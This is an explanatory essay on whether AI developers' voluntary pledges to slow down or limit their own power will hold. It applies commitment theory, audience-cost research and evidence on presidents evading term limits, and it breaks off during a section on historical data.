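# How durable are voluntary commitments by AI developers to limit their own power?

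## What does it mean for an AI developer to limit its own power?

A voluntary commitment by an AI developer is a public promise to restrict what the company builds, how fast it builds, what customers may do with its products, or who controls the company. The law does not require most of these promises, and the company can usually withdraw them. Governments make similar promises about their own powers.

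*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of the four largest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. At 10am US Eastern time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30pm. At 7pm Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that the talk had been a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season stunt.

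In theory, the labs could slow the development of their models at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But competition, profit and a White House that wants to keep the US lead over China all discourage them from doing so. What would make a company keep a promise to slow down when it has a better model ready and a rival is about to release one?

A self-binding pledge is a public promise by which someone who holds power restricts their own later choices. Most of what the four men wrote that day was not yet such a promise, because agreeing that the industry ought to slow down restricts nobody's choices. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan, and only the first step meets the definition. In that step, Anthropic committed to letting outside assessors work inside the company with access close to an employee's, whatever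 its rivals did. The second step requires AI companies across the democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and Amodei expects some of that coordination to be legally difficult without government support. The third requires agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that training continues, but developers take long enough to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

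### Four kinds of limit

The most direct pledges limit which models a developer builds or releases. A company with the most capable model can do things that others can't and decide who else gets to do them, so holding the model back means giving up some of that power as well as income. In the broadest example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from November, that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

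Limits on use allow a model to exist but prohibit some of its applications. ABC News reported that Amodei has proposed that governments agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, and that he thinks this is the most feasible of the proposed international agreements. A company can write the same ban into its own terms of service. It then keeps all of its technical capability but gives up certain uses, including some that a paying customer might want.

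Other pledges concern ownership and control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A company can also cap what investors may earn, or give outside trustees the right to appoint directors. Such arrangements take power from founders and shareholders, but the company as a whole may stay as strong as before. Ordinary business decisions can easily be mistaken for limits of this kind. Altman announced in September 2026 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision concerned only timing and restricted nothing after December.

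Finally, states limit themselves. Amodei draws an analogy to the Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles but left each country its deterrent. A state that signs such a treaty gives up part of its capacity to coerce others. An AI counterpart would be the "speed limit" that Amodei suggests for systems able to develop improved versions of themselves. A government that agreed to one would hold back its own companies, which are a source of its military and economic strength. Amodei ranks this among the hardest agreements to reach.

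### How a pledge fails

Suppose a company publishes a rule that it will not release any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. While the company's models are too weak to do that, the rule doesn't restrict what it releases. The date, event or measured capability at which a limit begins to bind is called its trigger, and in this case it is a test result.

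Once the result comes in, the company can either breach the rule by releasing the model while the rule is still on its website, or first revise the rule, by whatever procedure it allows, so that it no longer forbids the release. A critic can show a breach by comparing the company's conduct with the current text. After a revision the two match again, so the critic has to argue about what the text used to say and why it changed.

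Presidents who try to escape term limits usually do so by changing the rules. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time in office ran out. It counted 60 attempts to get around the limit. No president ignored the constitution outright, and 40 of the attempts relied on amending it. Anyone who watches AI companies only for breaches of their commitments could therefore miss a more common kind of failure, in which companies revise the commitments themselves.

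Some revisions are honest, though. A safety rule written for one generation of models may be wrong for the next, and a rule that nobody can change will sometimes do harm. Economists saw the same problem when they considered binding governments to fixed long-run rules on taxes and interest rates, which leave policymakers little room to respond to unexpected events. The text alone rarely shows whether a company revised a rule to correct it or to escape it, but the timing helps. A rule that loosens just as a model is about to trigger it deserves more suspicion than one that loosens years earlier.

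### Why sincerity is not enough

A company can make a promise sincerely and still want to drop it later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this general problem in 1977. In one of their examples, as retold by Econlib, an online economics library, a government announces that it will not compensate people whose houses flood, because it doesn't want them to build in places that flood. The policy is a good one, but once a flood has damaged houses that are already there, the best thing to do is to help. People who expect this help build in those places anyway.

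A promise can be worth making now but worth breaking later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott found it in taxation, where a government can offer a tax cut to attract investment and withdraw it once investors have spent their money. The problem does not require bad faith. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on their work explains that it arises even when policymakers want exactly what citizens want, because the constraints policymakers face change over time. Similarly, Simón Bolívar, the South American independence leader, warned that nothing was more dangerous than leaving one citizen in power for a long time, then took executive office and changed his position.

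Whether Altman and Musk keep to their statements of September 2026 therefore depends less on their sincerity than on what each stands to gain by abandoning them when a slower pace would mean releasing a model second.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. One way to make a promise credible is to take the decision away from whoever will be tempted to break it. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area did this with inflation by giving monetary policy to independent central bankers, with a price-stability objective written down in advance. According to the Nobel Prize account, the design of institutions determines which policies people will believe.

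Another way is to ensure that backing out would hurt the developer. This requires enforcers, meaning people or bodies able to punish a breach. A president may face courts, legislators, party allies and voters. An AI company faces staff who can resign, investors and customers who can leave, and regulators where the law reaches. Some punishment requires no formal power, such as an audience cost, which is the support or reputation that an actor loses by going back on a public promise. The idea goes back to *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which presents a mathematical model of crises between states. In the model, a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost at home, and that cost rises the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Chief executives who publicly endorse a slowdown may have exposed themselves to a similar cost, but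 it is much less clear how large it would be and who would impose it.

### Why compare AI companies with presidents?

Few AI pledges are more than a few years old, and even fewer have faced the conditions that would trigger them. Presidential term limits offer a longer record. A term limit is a constitutional rule that caps how long one person may serve as president. The most common form allows two consecutive terms, as in the United States. Some countries let a former president return after someone else has served a term, and others, mostly in Latin America, allow only one term. A term usually lasts four to seven years. More than 60 percent of constitutions that provide for a directly elected president contain some form of term limit.

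The purpose is to restrict power itself, whether or not anyone has misused it. A president who stays in office long enough can fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees, until those bodies serve the president instead of acting as a check. Long-serving presidents are also much better known than their challengers, which gives them an advantage in elections.

Term limits are useful for thinking about AI because they involve a power-holder, a rule written earlier, and a known moment when the rule starts to constrain the power-holder. The known moment is the rarest of the three. Versteeg and colleagues observe that anyone can tell when a president has reached the limit, and they think this clarity changes how rulers behave. A ruler can ignore a vague clause but has to respond to a fixed number of years. For example, China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution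 and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of serving beyond ten years, the Communist Party had the constitution changed first, although hardly anyone was in a position to resist.

Anthropic's statement that it would stop does poorly by that standard, because its trigger is a belief held by the company's own leaders. No outsider could tell when they had formed that belief, or prove that they had held it and carried on. A pledge tied to a measured capability does better, provided that someone other than the company can check the measurement.

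The comparison is imperfect because a term limit is constitutional law, while a company writes its own pledge. Amending a constitution usually takes a supermajority in the legislature, a referendum or both, and in some countries a court can strike the amendment down. A company may need only a decision by its managers or board to change its pledge. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a precommitment by the whole political community, which restricts its own freedom to keep a leader it likes. The president is only the person the rule removes, whereas an AI company that limits itself both makes the commitment and loses power under it.

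On the other hand, constitutional law is less rigid than it sounds. Ginsburg and colleagues propose treating term limits as default rules, which a leader with enough political support can overcome through the amendment procedure. Term limits would then differ from a company's published policy mostly in how much support a change requires. If so, presidents should be easier to bind than companies, and a weakness found even in term limits should worry anyone who relies on a company's word. But this is only a presumption, because a company's engineers can resign in a week and its customers can switch suppliers in a day, whereas most voters have to wait for an election. The comparison therefore has to be tested point by point before anyone relies on it.

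### What "durable" means

A limit is durable if it is still in force, and its maker still obeys it, after the trigger has arrived and obeying it means giving up something the maker wants. A company fails this standard whether it revises its rule just before the trigger or breaks it just after. Obedience that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of durability. For example, a president who is ill or tired of the job and leaves on schedule has obeyed the constitution, but that is little evidence of whether it could have constrained someone who badly wanted to stay.

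A pledge that has never been tested is therefore not evidence of durability. A company that promises to hold back dangerous models, and has never had one, has kept its promise, but the promise has not yet constrained it, just as a two-term limit has not yet constrained a president two years into a first term.

The survey by Versteeg and colleagues is similarly strict, including a president only once the permitted time has run out. It therefore omits Xi Jinping. China had removed the limit in March 2018, but Xi's second term ran until 2023, so he could technically still have left on time. This caution looks right, because what politicians say before a limit is reached can mislead in either direction. In Mauritania, President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz said he was not afraid to change the constitution, and members of the ruling party petitioned for an amendment, but he stepped down anyway.

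Many of the AI pledges of 2026 are at that stage or an earlier one. In November Amodei described a set of voluntary measures at Anthropic as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time", and until a company formalises a measure, there may be no settled text to breach or revise. The promise to admit outside evaluators is more definite because it took effect at once, but it won't be seriously tested until an evaluator finds something the company would much prefer to keep private.

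## Why would anyone keep a promise that no court enforces?

Even a constitutional limit depends on more than a court. Judges can rule that a president's term has ended, but they command no soldiers, so someone else has to act on the ruling. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, starts from the premise that no third party can enforce a contract obliging a country's ruler to hold elections, so rulers who hold them, and leave when they lose, must have reasons of their own. An AI company that keeps a pledge the law doesn't require needs such reasons too. Other people may be ready to punish a breach, the company may expect to lose standing if it breaks its word, or it may have made it hard for itself to do otherwise.

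### Enforcement by other people

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats enforcing limits on a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, two social groups can restrain the ruler only by acting together, and a constitution works if both will rebel when the ruler violates the rights of either. This is hard to arrange because a ruler who takes from one group can share the proceeds with the other, which then has little reason to risk rebelling. But where both would resist, the ruler respects the limit out of self-interest, and Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing.

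Fearon extends the idea to a large population and drops the assumption that everyone can see what the ruler does. In each round, the ruler receives a fixed sum and decides how much of it to hand out. Citizens then choose whether to protest. Each protester suffers some loss whatever happens, and the ruler falls only if enough citizens protest. Even when everyone can see how the ruler divided the money, the ruler may keep all of it while everyone stays at home, because a person who expects to protest alone would suffer that loss and change nothing. If citizens see only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, this becomes the only stable outcome.

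Elections solve the problem by giving people a shared signal. Everyone knows when the vote is due, so if the ruler cancels it, each citizen notices and knows that the others have noticed too. In the version published five years later, Fearon (2011) attributes this effect to an electoral calendar and known rules. The result also combines what individuals privately know about the ruler's performance. A ruler who loses can therefore expect many people to protest at once if they refuse to go, so they leave before the protests start.

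The end of a president's last permitted term is a similar signal, and Ginsburg and colleagues think term limits are very likely easier to enforce because they are clear. An AI pledge may or may not have this advantage. Suppose several engineers privately suspect their company of rushing a safety test. An engineer who resigns alone loses a job and probably changes little. If the company had published both its threshold and the test result, all of them would learn at the same moment that it had crossed its own line. If managers keep the result to themselves, each engineer has only a private suspicion, like the citizen who sees only one share of the money.

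### Audience costs

In Fearon's 1994 model of international crises, a leader who concedes loses whatever was in dispute, whether the concession comes on the first day or later. A leader who made public threats before conceding also suffers an additional loss, called an audience cost, because people at home saw both the threat and the retreat.

Audience costs can affect a crisis in two ways, according to the theory summarized in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011). A leader who accepts the risk of an audience cost shows the other side that the threat is serious. The cost can also lead someone who would otherwise have backed down to prefer fighting. If both sides commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up at war.

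If an AI company releases a model that some people think is dangerous, they will object whether or not the company had promised to hold it back. The promise creates an audience cost only if they object more strongly because the company broke its word.

### Giving up the choice

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard illustration of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and the phrase "tied to the mast" later appeared in a dispute over Anthropic's own rules. Ulysses knows that he will change his mind, so he makes sure in advance that changing it will have no effect. His plan depends on the crew, who control the ropes and can't hear him plead.

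The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in how people can bind themselves to influence others. In a game of chicken, two teenagers drive straight at each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Schelling's general statement of the point, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A laboratory that promises to slow down in the hope that its rivals will follow has something in common with both this driver and Ulysses, who bound himself to guard against his own later wishes.

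Governments can rarely make it impossible to break their own promises, but they can give someone else a veto. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how this happened in seventeenth-century England. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer change the terms of its loans alone, and people became much more willing to lend to it. The article's opening argument, excerpted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, is that a rule has very different economic effects when a ruler can readily revise it than when the ruler can't. Lenders therefore have to ask who can change the terms as well as what the terms are, and so does anyone reading a company's safety policy.

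Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. They discuss how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One such guarantee would be to build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to do so. But other governments would have to be confident that the systems they knew about lacked those abilities and that no secret ones existed.

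### A condition for keeping a limit

A simple inequality brings these explanations together. An actor keeps a limit if

B ≤ pL + A

Here B is what the actor gains by breaking the limit rather than keeping it, p is the probability that the enforcers act together, and L is what the actor loses if they do. A is the audience cost, which the actor bears whether or not the enforcers act.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10, L is 25 and A is 2. If p is 0.3, then pL + A is 7.5 + 2 = 9.5, which is less than B, so the actor breaks the limit. If p rises to 0.4, pL + A becomes 12 and the limit holds. If a rival's advance then makes breaking the limit more attractive, raising B to 14, the limit fails again, although the enforcers are as ready to act as before.

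Rearranging the inequality shows that a limit needs enough enforcement for p to be at least (B − A)/L. In the example, that minimum is 0.32 before the rival's advance and 0.48 after it. Without the audience cost, the original minimum would have been 0.40. An audience cost of this size therefore can't replace enforcement, because it changes the outcome only when p is between 0.32 and 0.40.

Institutional design works by changing these quantities. A clear trigger raises p, because enforcers then know when to act. A deposit that the company forfeits after a breach raises L. A veto prevents the company from collecting B without someone else's agreement. Money spent in advance to show good faith does none of these things. Patell and Guest point out that an actor who intends to break the promise later would gladly spend the same money to appear trustworthy.

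The size of B depends partly on how well the actor does under the rule. Fearon illustrates this with a model based on the work of the political scientist Adam Przeworski, in which a rich party and a poor party can either hold elections or fight for permanent control. Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of what there is to govern, and the rich would win a fight nine times out of ten. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to them, so they accept elections only if they have at least a 72 percent chance of winning them. An actor that would do well without the rules must therefore expect to do well under them before it will accept them. An AI company with a large lead may likewise refuse a limit that would let everyone else catch up.

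The inequality is a simplification because its terms affect one another. Investors and employees with shares also profit when a company releases a better model, so a rise in B can make them less willing to punish the release. In Patell and Guest's most extreme case, AI gives one state a decisive advantage over all the others. That state would gain enormously from breaking a promise, and the others would have lost much of their ability to punish it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

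A company that can revise its pledge has to make the calculation twice, once for breaching it and once for revising it. Revising it will often do the company less harm, because both p and A are likely to be lower. The limit holds only if the company has reason to reject both options.

### Do audiences punish broken promises?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the American president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops but sends none, even though the invasion continues. The United States stays out in both, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had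 made the threat. Tomz found these audience costs, the approval a leader loses by backing down, across a wide range of conditions. They were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

In early 2023 researchers ran an audience-cost experiment with about three thousand people in each of seven democracies: Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Leaders who backed down lost support in all seven, but on average the effect was about half as large as in the original American research.

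Tomz tested threats to act, but most AI pledges are promises to refrain from something. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, tested both with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They compared each president who broke a commitment with one who took the same action without breaking one. Some respondents also read that new information had prompted the president to change course.

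| What the president did | Approval | Difference from a consistent president |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | −22 points |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | +14 points |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | −12 points |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% | −2 points |

Respondents penalized the president about half as much for breaking a promise to stay out as for making an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may take "we will stay out" to mean only "for now", whereas the threat named the action that would trigger it. Respondents were also more likely to assume that a president who went in had learned something new, even when nobody had told them so. A 2023 replication did not reproduce the penalty for going in after promising to stay out. The evidence that people punish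 broken promises is therefore weaker for promises to refrain, which are the kind AI companies usually make.

Surveys also measure how people react to a short story they have just read, which may not predict how they would treat a real leader. Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public already wanted a hard line and had often pressed the leader to make the threat. That makes it hard to tell whether people were angry about the inconsistency or the policy.

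The damage from breaking a promise may also depend on how people view whoever broke it. In 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future military build-up by either China or Japan, and some also learned that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. That information reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was 5 points and not statistically significant. The difference between the two countries did not appear on other measures, such as trust in their governments. Still, customers who like a new AI model may similarly forgive the promise its maker broke to release it.

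The historian Marc Trachtenberg was also sceptical in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to a reply by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, Trachtenberg claims, among other things, that opponents ignore leaders' public commitments and that other factors better explain the outcomes of crises. Slantchev answers that part of the criticism does not apply, because the theory does not cover whether some kinds of government generate audience costs better than others.

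Defenders of the theory have another reply to the historical evidence. If audience costs are high, sensible leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for backing down. This defence is reasonable, but it gives little reassurance to anyone relying on an AI pledge. If leaders avoid promises that would be damaging to break, the promises they do make are more likely to be ones they can break with little penalty.

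*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to avoid the problem by estimating each country's audience costs from its behaviour in real disputes. It finds that a free press and the rules for appointing or removing the executive are important influences on those costs. A company's nearest equivalents would be reporters who can find out what it did and a board that can dismiss its chief executive.

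An audience cost also has to be visible to the people the promise is meant to convince. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies don't see the mechanism as theorists do. A more recent experiment, *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, found that people in a threatened country recognise that the other side's leader would face audience costs for backing down. But the 1,404 respondents were Americans, so the result doesn't establish whether an authoritarian government would recognise this too.

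### Vague promises and good excuses

Snyder and Borghard report that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually left open when and how they would respond, and often what would provoke them. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing".

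A leader in a crisis uses threats to put pressure on an opponent, but also needs to find out how far the opponent will go. A leader who makes an irrevocable threat before learning this may have to fight an unnecessary war. Similarly, an AI company doesn't know exactly what its next model will be able to do or what its rivals will release, so it will be tempted to promise "appropriate safeguards" instead of naming a test score and a required response. The vague wording lets the company adjust honestly, but it also lowers both A and p, because critics can't prove that the company broke its promise and staff can't tell when to act.

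Leaders who back down from a threat can explain it in several ways. They can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a concession on another issue made a response unnecessary. They can point to a minor measure, such as an Olympic boycott, as proof that they carried out the threat. Or they can say that they will respond later and by other means. An AI company could easily make similar arguments, saying that a worrying test result falls short of the capability named in its pledge, or that a cheaper safeguard meets the pledge's purpose.

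In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the excuse of new information almost removed the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, and it made a president who abandoned a threat more popular than one who had never made it. The new information in the main experiment combined fresh intelligence with the agreement of military experts. A follow-up survey tested the two separately and found that either one softened the penalty.

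In the illustrative example, suppose p is 0.35. The right-hand side of the inequality is 8.75 + 2 = 10.75, so the limit holds. If a good excuse reduces A to zero, the total falls to 8.75 and the limit breaks. A company is well placed to produce such an excuse because it usually knows more about its own models than anyone else does. Outsiders can tell whether the new information behind the excuse is real only if someone independent can see the same evidence.

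### Who is bound?

Elster later came to doubt that constitutions resemble Ulysses, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations. A legislature that adopts a two-term limit, for example, may have a particular president in mind.

A rule that limits other people is easier to sustain than one that limits its own makers, because those who wanted it often still want it when it takes effect and have a reason to defend it against the person it restricts. When a company makes a rule for itself, no separate group has that reason, so the rule may lose its backing just when it begins to matter if the managers change their minds. Such a company is more like Ulysses than a constitution is, but Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore his pleas to be released, while a company's staff are normally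 expected to obey its managers.

A company can correct this by giving outsiders or trustees a right that they will want to use. It can also make a promise that mainly binds others. A chief executive who calls for a speed limit on the whole industry may be trying to restrict competitors. The limit could still be useful, since each company would have a reason to report its rivals' breaches. But because of that motive, a company's enthusiasm for a common rule is poor evidence that it would follow the rule alone.

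Even when a company's managers make a pledge to bind themselves, it ends up binding their successors. Patell and Guest raise this problem for states, whose intentions can change as officials are replaced or revise their aims. A promise that rests on one chief executive's convictions gives a successor no reason to keep it.

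## How often do presidents get round term limits, and how?

The survey by Versteeg and colleagues covers 234 occasions from 2000 to August 2018. Each occasion is a date, so the same president can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia appears for 2006, by which time an amendment had allowed him a second term, and again for 2010, when he tried for a third and failed.

For each country, the authors used news reports and scholarship to write a memo answering the same set of questions: how the leader had come to power, whether the leader tried to stay, by what means, how the public responded and, if the attempt failed, why. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded.

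### What counts as an attempt

A president who is still in office after the limit required them to leave has plainly got round it, but failed attempts are harder to identify. Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step as an attempt, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case. Where there was none, they looked for concrete action by the president and for social unrest such as large protests or a campaign of intimidation.

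Zambia's Frederick Chiluba met this test. His supporters harassed opponents of a third term and his government drafted a bill, which he abandoned the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might fail. Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner did not meet it. Her supporters suggested a third term in 2012 and crowds protested, but she never took up the idea. Her case was evidently borderline, because a footnote in the same essay lists her as the only woman among those who tried.

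The definition also leaves out presidents who wanted to stay but saw no way to do it. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted more time but never pursued it because he knew he would fail. The limit may well have constrained him, but his case isn't counted as an attempt.

In six of the 60 cases, the person who stood to gain was a past or future president. In Turkey, for example, an outgoing president changed the rules to the benefit of his successor, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

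### Five routes

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the attempts by the main method each president used.

| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret or remove the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a loyal successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

These counts are safer to use than the percentages published with them, which put the six court cases at 15 percent of the total instead of 10. Nine attempts combined routes, and all nine succeeded.

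Rwanda amended its constitution in 2015 to let President Paul Kagame run again, even though the term limit had extra protection. Most amendments needed three-quarters of each chamber of parliament, but a change to the president's term also needed a referendum. Out of about 6 million voters, 3.6 million signed petitions asking parliament to let Kagame run. His party endorsed the idea only after the signatures had passed a certain number. Parliament approved the amendment, and 98.9 percent of voters supported it in the referendum. Kagame, who had not said what he wanted until then, agreed to run but added that he didn't think the country needed "an eternal leader".

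The amendment gave only Kagame another seven-year term. A new limit of two five-year terms would then apply to him as if he had never served, so he could stay until 2034. His successors could serve at most ten years. The referendum requirement was meant to make the limit harder to change, but the vote gave the change public endorsement.

Presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded more often than those who asked for one extra term. Sixteen of the 40 amendments proposed to abolish the limit, and all 16 passed. Fifteen proposed one extra term, and 11 of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the difference is due more to the presidents than to the proposals, since presidents who are most secure in power have no reason to ask for only one term. The 100% success rate for abolition also depends on how they classified presidents who tried twice. In 2002 Bakili Muluzi of Malawi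 proposed abolishing the limit and fell three votes short in parliament. He then proposed a single extra term, which also failed.

A modest amendment can also be the first of several. The peace agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term. In 2003 Emomali Rahmon won a referendum that allowed him two more, and in 2016 another referendum removed the limit altogether. Uganda abolished its term limit in 2005, but a rule still barred anyone over 75 from the presidency. Yoweri Museveni would have been 77 at the next election, so in 2017 he had the legislature remove that rule as well.

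**A new constitution.** When a country replaces its constitution, a president can argue that terms served under the old one no longer count. Five presidents relied mainly on this argument and three more used it alongside another route, and it worked legally every time.

Evo Morales won the presidency of Bolivia in 2005 and oversaw a new constitution, in force from 2009, that allowed two consecutive terms. During negotiations over the text, he reportedly promised not to run in 2014. But in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his years in office before 2009 didn't count toward the limit, and in 2014 he ran and won.

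Presidents can't easily use a new constitution to stay in power, because the assembly rewriting it may make changes they don't want. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe and got one that included term limits for the first time. Winning in court doesn't guarantee another term either. Senegal's constitutional court accepted Abdoulaye Wade's argument that his term count had restarted, but he lost the 2012 election and left office. The survey records this case as a success.

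**The courts.** Morales next faced a term limit in January 2020. He asked voters to relax it, and in 2016 they narrowly refused. His supporters then went to the constitutional tribunal, which removed the limit in November 2017. It held that term limits violated the right to political participation under international human rights law. Although the limit appeared in four articles of the constitution, the tribunal also held that the drafters had not really intended it, because they had accepted it only as a compromise to get the text approved.

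Courts in Nicaragua and Honduras used human rights arguments to remove presidential term limits. The Nicaraguan judges added that barring Daniel Ortega from re-election would cause his "political death". In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the human rights claim, advising that there is no human right to indefinite re-election.

Versteeg and colleagues count the Bolivian ruling as a success, but their own rule excludes it because Morales's term had not yet expired when they stopped collecting data. He resigned in November 2019 amid protests over a disputed election, before the new term could begin.

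Courts matter beyond the six cases in which presidents went through them, because they often help presidents who have taken another route. They ruled in the president's favour in five of the eight cases involving a new constitution. Overall, they helped in some way in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

**A loyal successor.** Russia's constitution barred a third consecutive term but allowed a former president to return after a gap. Vladimir Putin endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became prime minister under him in 2008. Observers generally thought Putin still held real power. An amendment passed that year lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six, and Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

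Most retiring presidents would like a friendly successor, so Versteeg and colleagues counted backing a successor as an attempt to get around term limits only when the candidate was widely seen as easy to control, such as a close relative or a political novice. Four of the six attempts failed, and one of the two successes is doubtful. Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan handed over to his son Ilham in October 2003, but he was already seriously ill and died within two months, so he can have had little control over what his son did.

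A president can also stay by putting off the election. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the year José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave. His government repeatedly said the country needed more time to prepare, and he didn't face an election until 2012. By then Angola had a new constitution, which restarted the count of his terms. He retired in 2017. Delay usually gains a president a couple of years at most, because the excuse requires real instability and becomes less convincing over time.

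### Legal in form

Forty-six of the 60 attempts were by leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections, and most relied on procedures in their constitutions. Versteeg and colleagues cite nine cases from 1870 to 1993 in which a leader ignored the limit, but they found none after 2000.

That finding depends on a generous reading of what it means to follow a constitution. Niger's constitution said that nobody could amend its term limit. When the constitutional court blocked Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum in 2009, he replaced the judges and ruled by decree, using emergency powers that required parliamentary approval, which he didn't have. He then held the referendum. The essay also describes delayed elections as arguably constitutional, but Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy*, a shorter account of the same research by the same authors, describes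 them as illegal.

Presidents who try to get round term limits now seem nearly always to offer a legal justification. Even a weak one gives judges, officials and party members a reason to cooperate, and opponents have to argue about the law before they can say that anyone broke it.

### Most limits hold, but most attacks succeed

Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and that about two-thirds of those succeeded. Out of 100 presidents at the limit, then, about 22 stay and 78 leave, about 67 of them without seriously trying to stay.

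The figure of a third is hard to match to the raw counts, since 60 out of 234 is 26 percent. A third would mean a total of about 180, perhaps because it leaves out some presidents who died or lost office before they were due to leave. On the raw counts, 26 out of 100 presidents try to stay, 17 succeed and 83 leave. With either total, most presidents leave, and most of those who try to stay succeed.

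If we know only that a president's last term is ending, the chance that the president will leave office is around 80 percent. Once the president's allies have introduced an amendment or gone to court, they will probably succeed, because about two-thirds of such attempts do.

Of the 78 presidents who left, only 11, or about one in seven, had seriously tried to stay. Some of the other 67 wanted to retire, and some, like Rawlings, wanted to stay but thought it hopeless. Nobody has separated the two groups, and Versteeg and colleagues say it would be very difficult to estimate the effect of term limits on whether presidents leave on time.

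The two-thirds success rate is also hard to interpret, because presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try. Presidents who try and fail lose time, political support and reputation. Those who try are therefore likely to be stronger than average, and the success rate would probably be lower if every president at the limit made an attempt.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached the limit tried to stay. Defense One puts the figure at 18 percent in well-established democracies. If attempts succeeded equally often everywhere, about 33 percent of presidents who reached the limit outside the strongest democracies would get round it, compared with 12 percent in well-established ones.

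The same distinction applies to an AI company's pledge. Even if most promises of some kind are kept, that is weak evidence that a company will keep one it has already started trying to escape. The presidential percentages can't be applied directly to companies, but a company that has begun drafting a weaker rule should be compared with presidents who have introduced an amendment, not with all presidents nearing the end of a term.

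### A longer record

In a 2011 study going back to 1875, Ginsburg and colleagues compared how long constitutions allowed leaders to serve with how long they actually served. Of the 644 heads of state subject to a limit, 292 left before reaching it, 281 left on time and 71 stayed past it.

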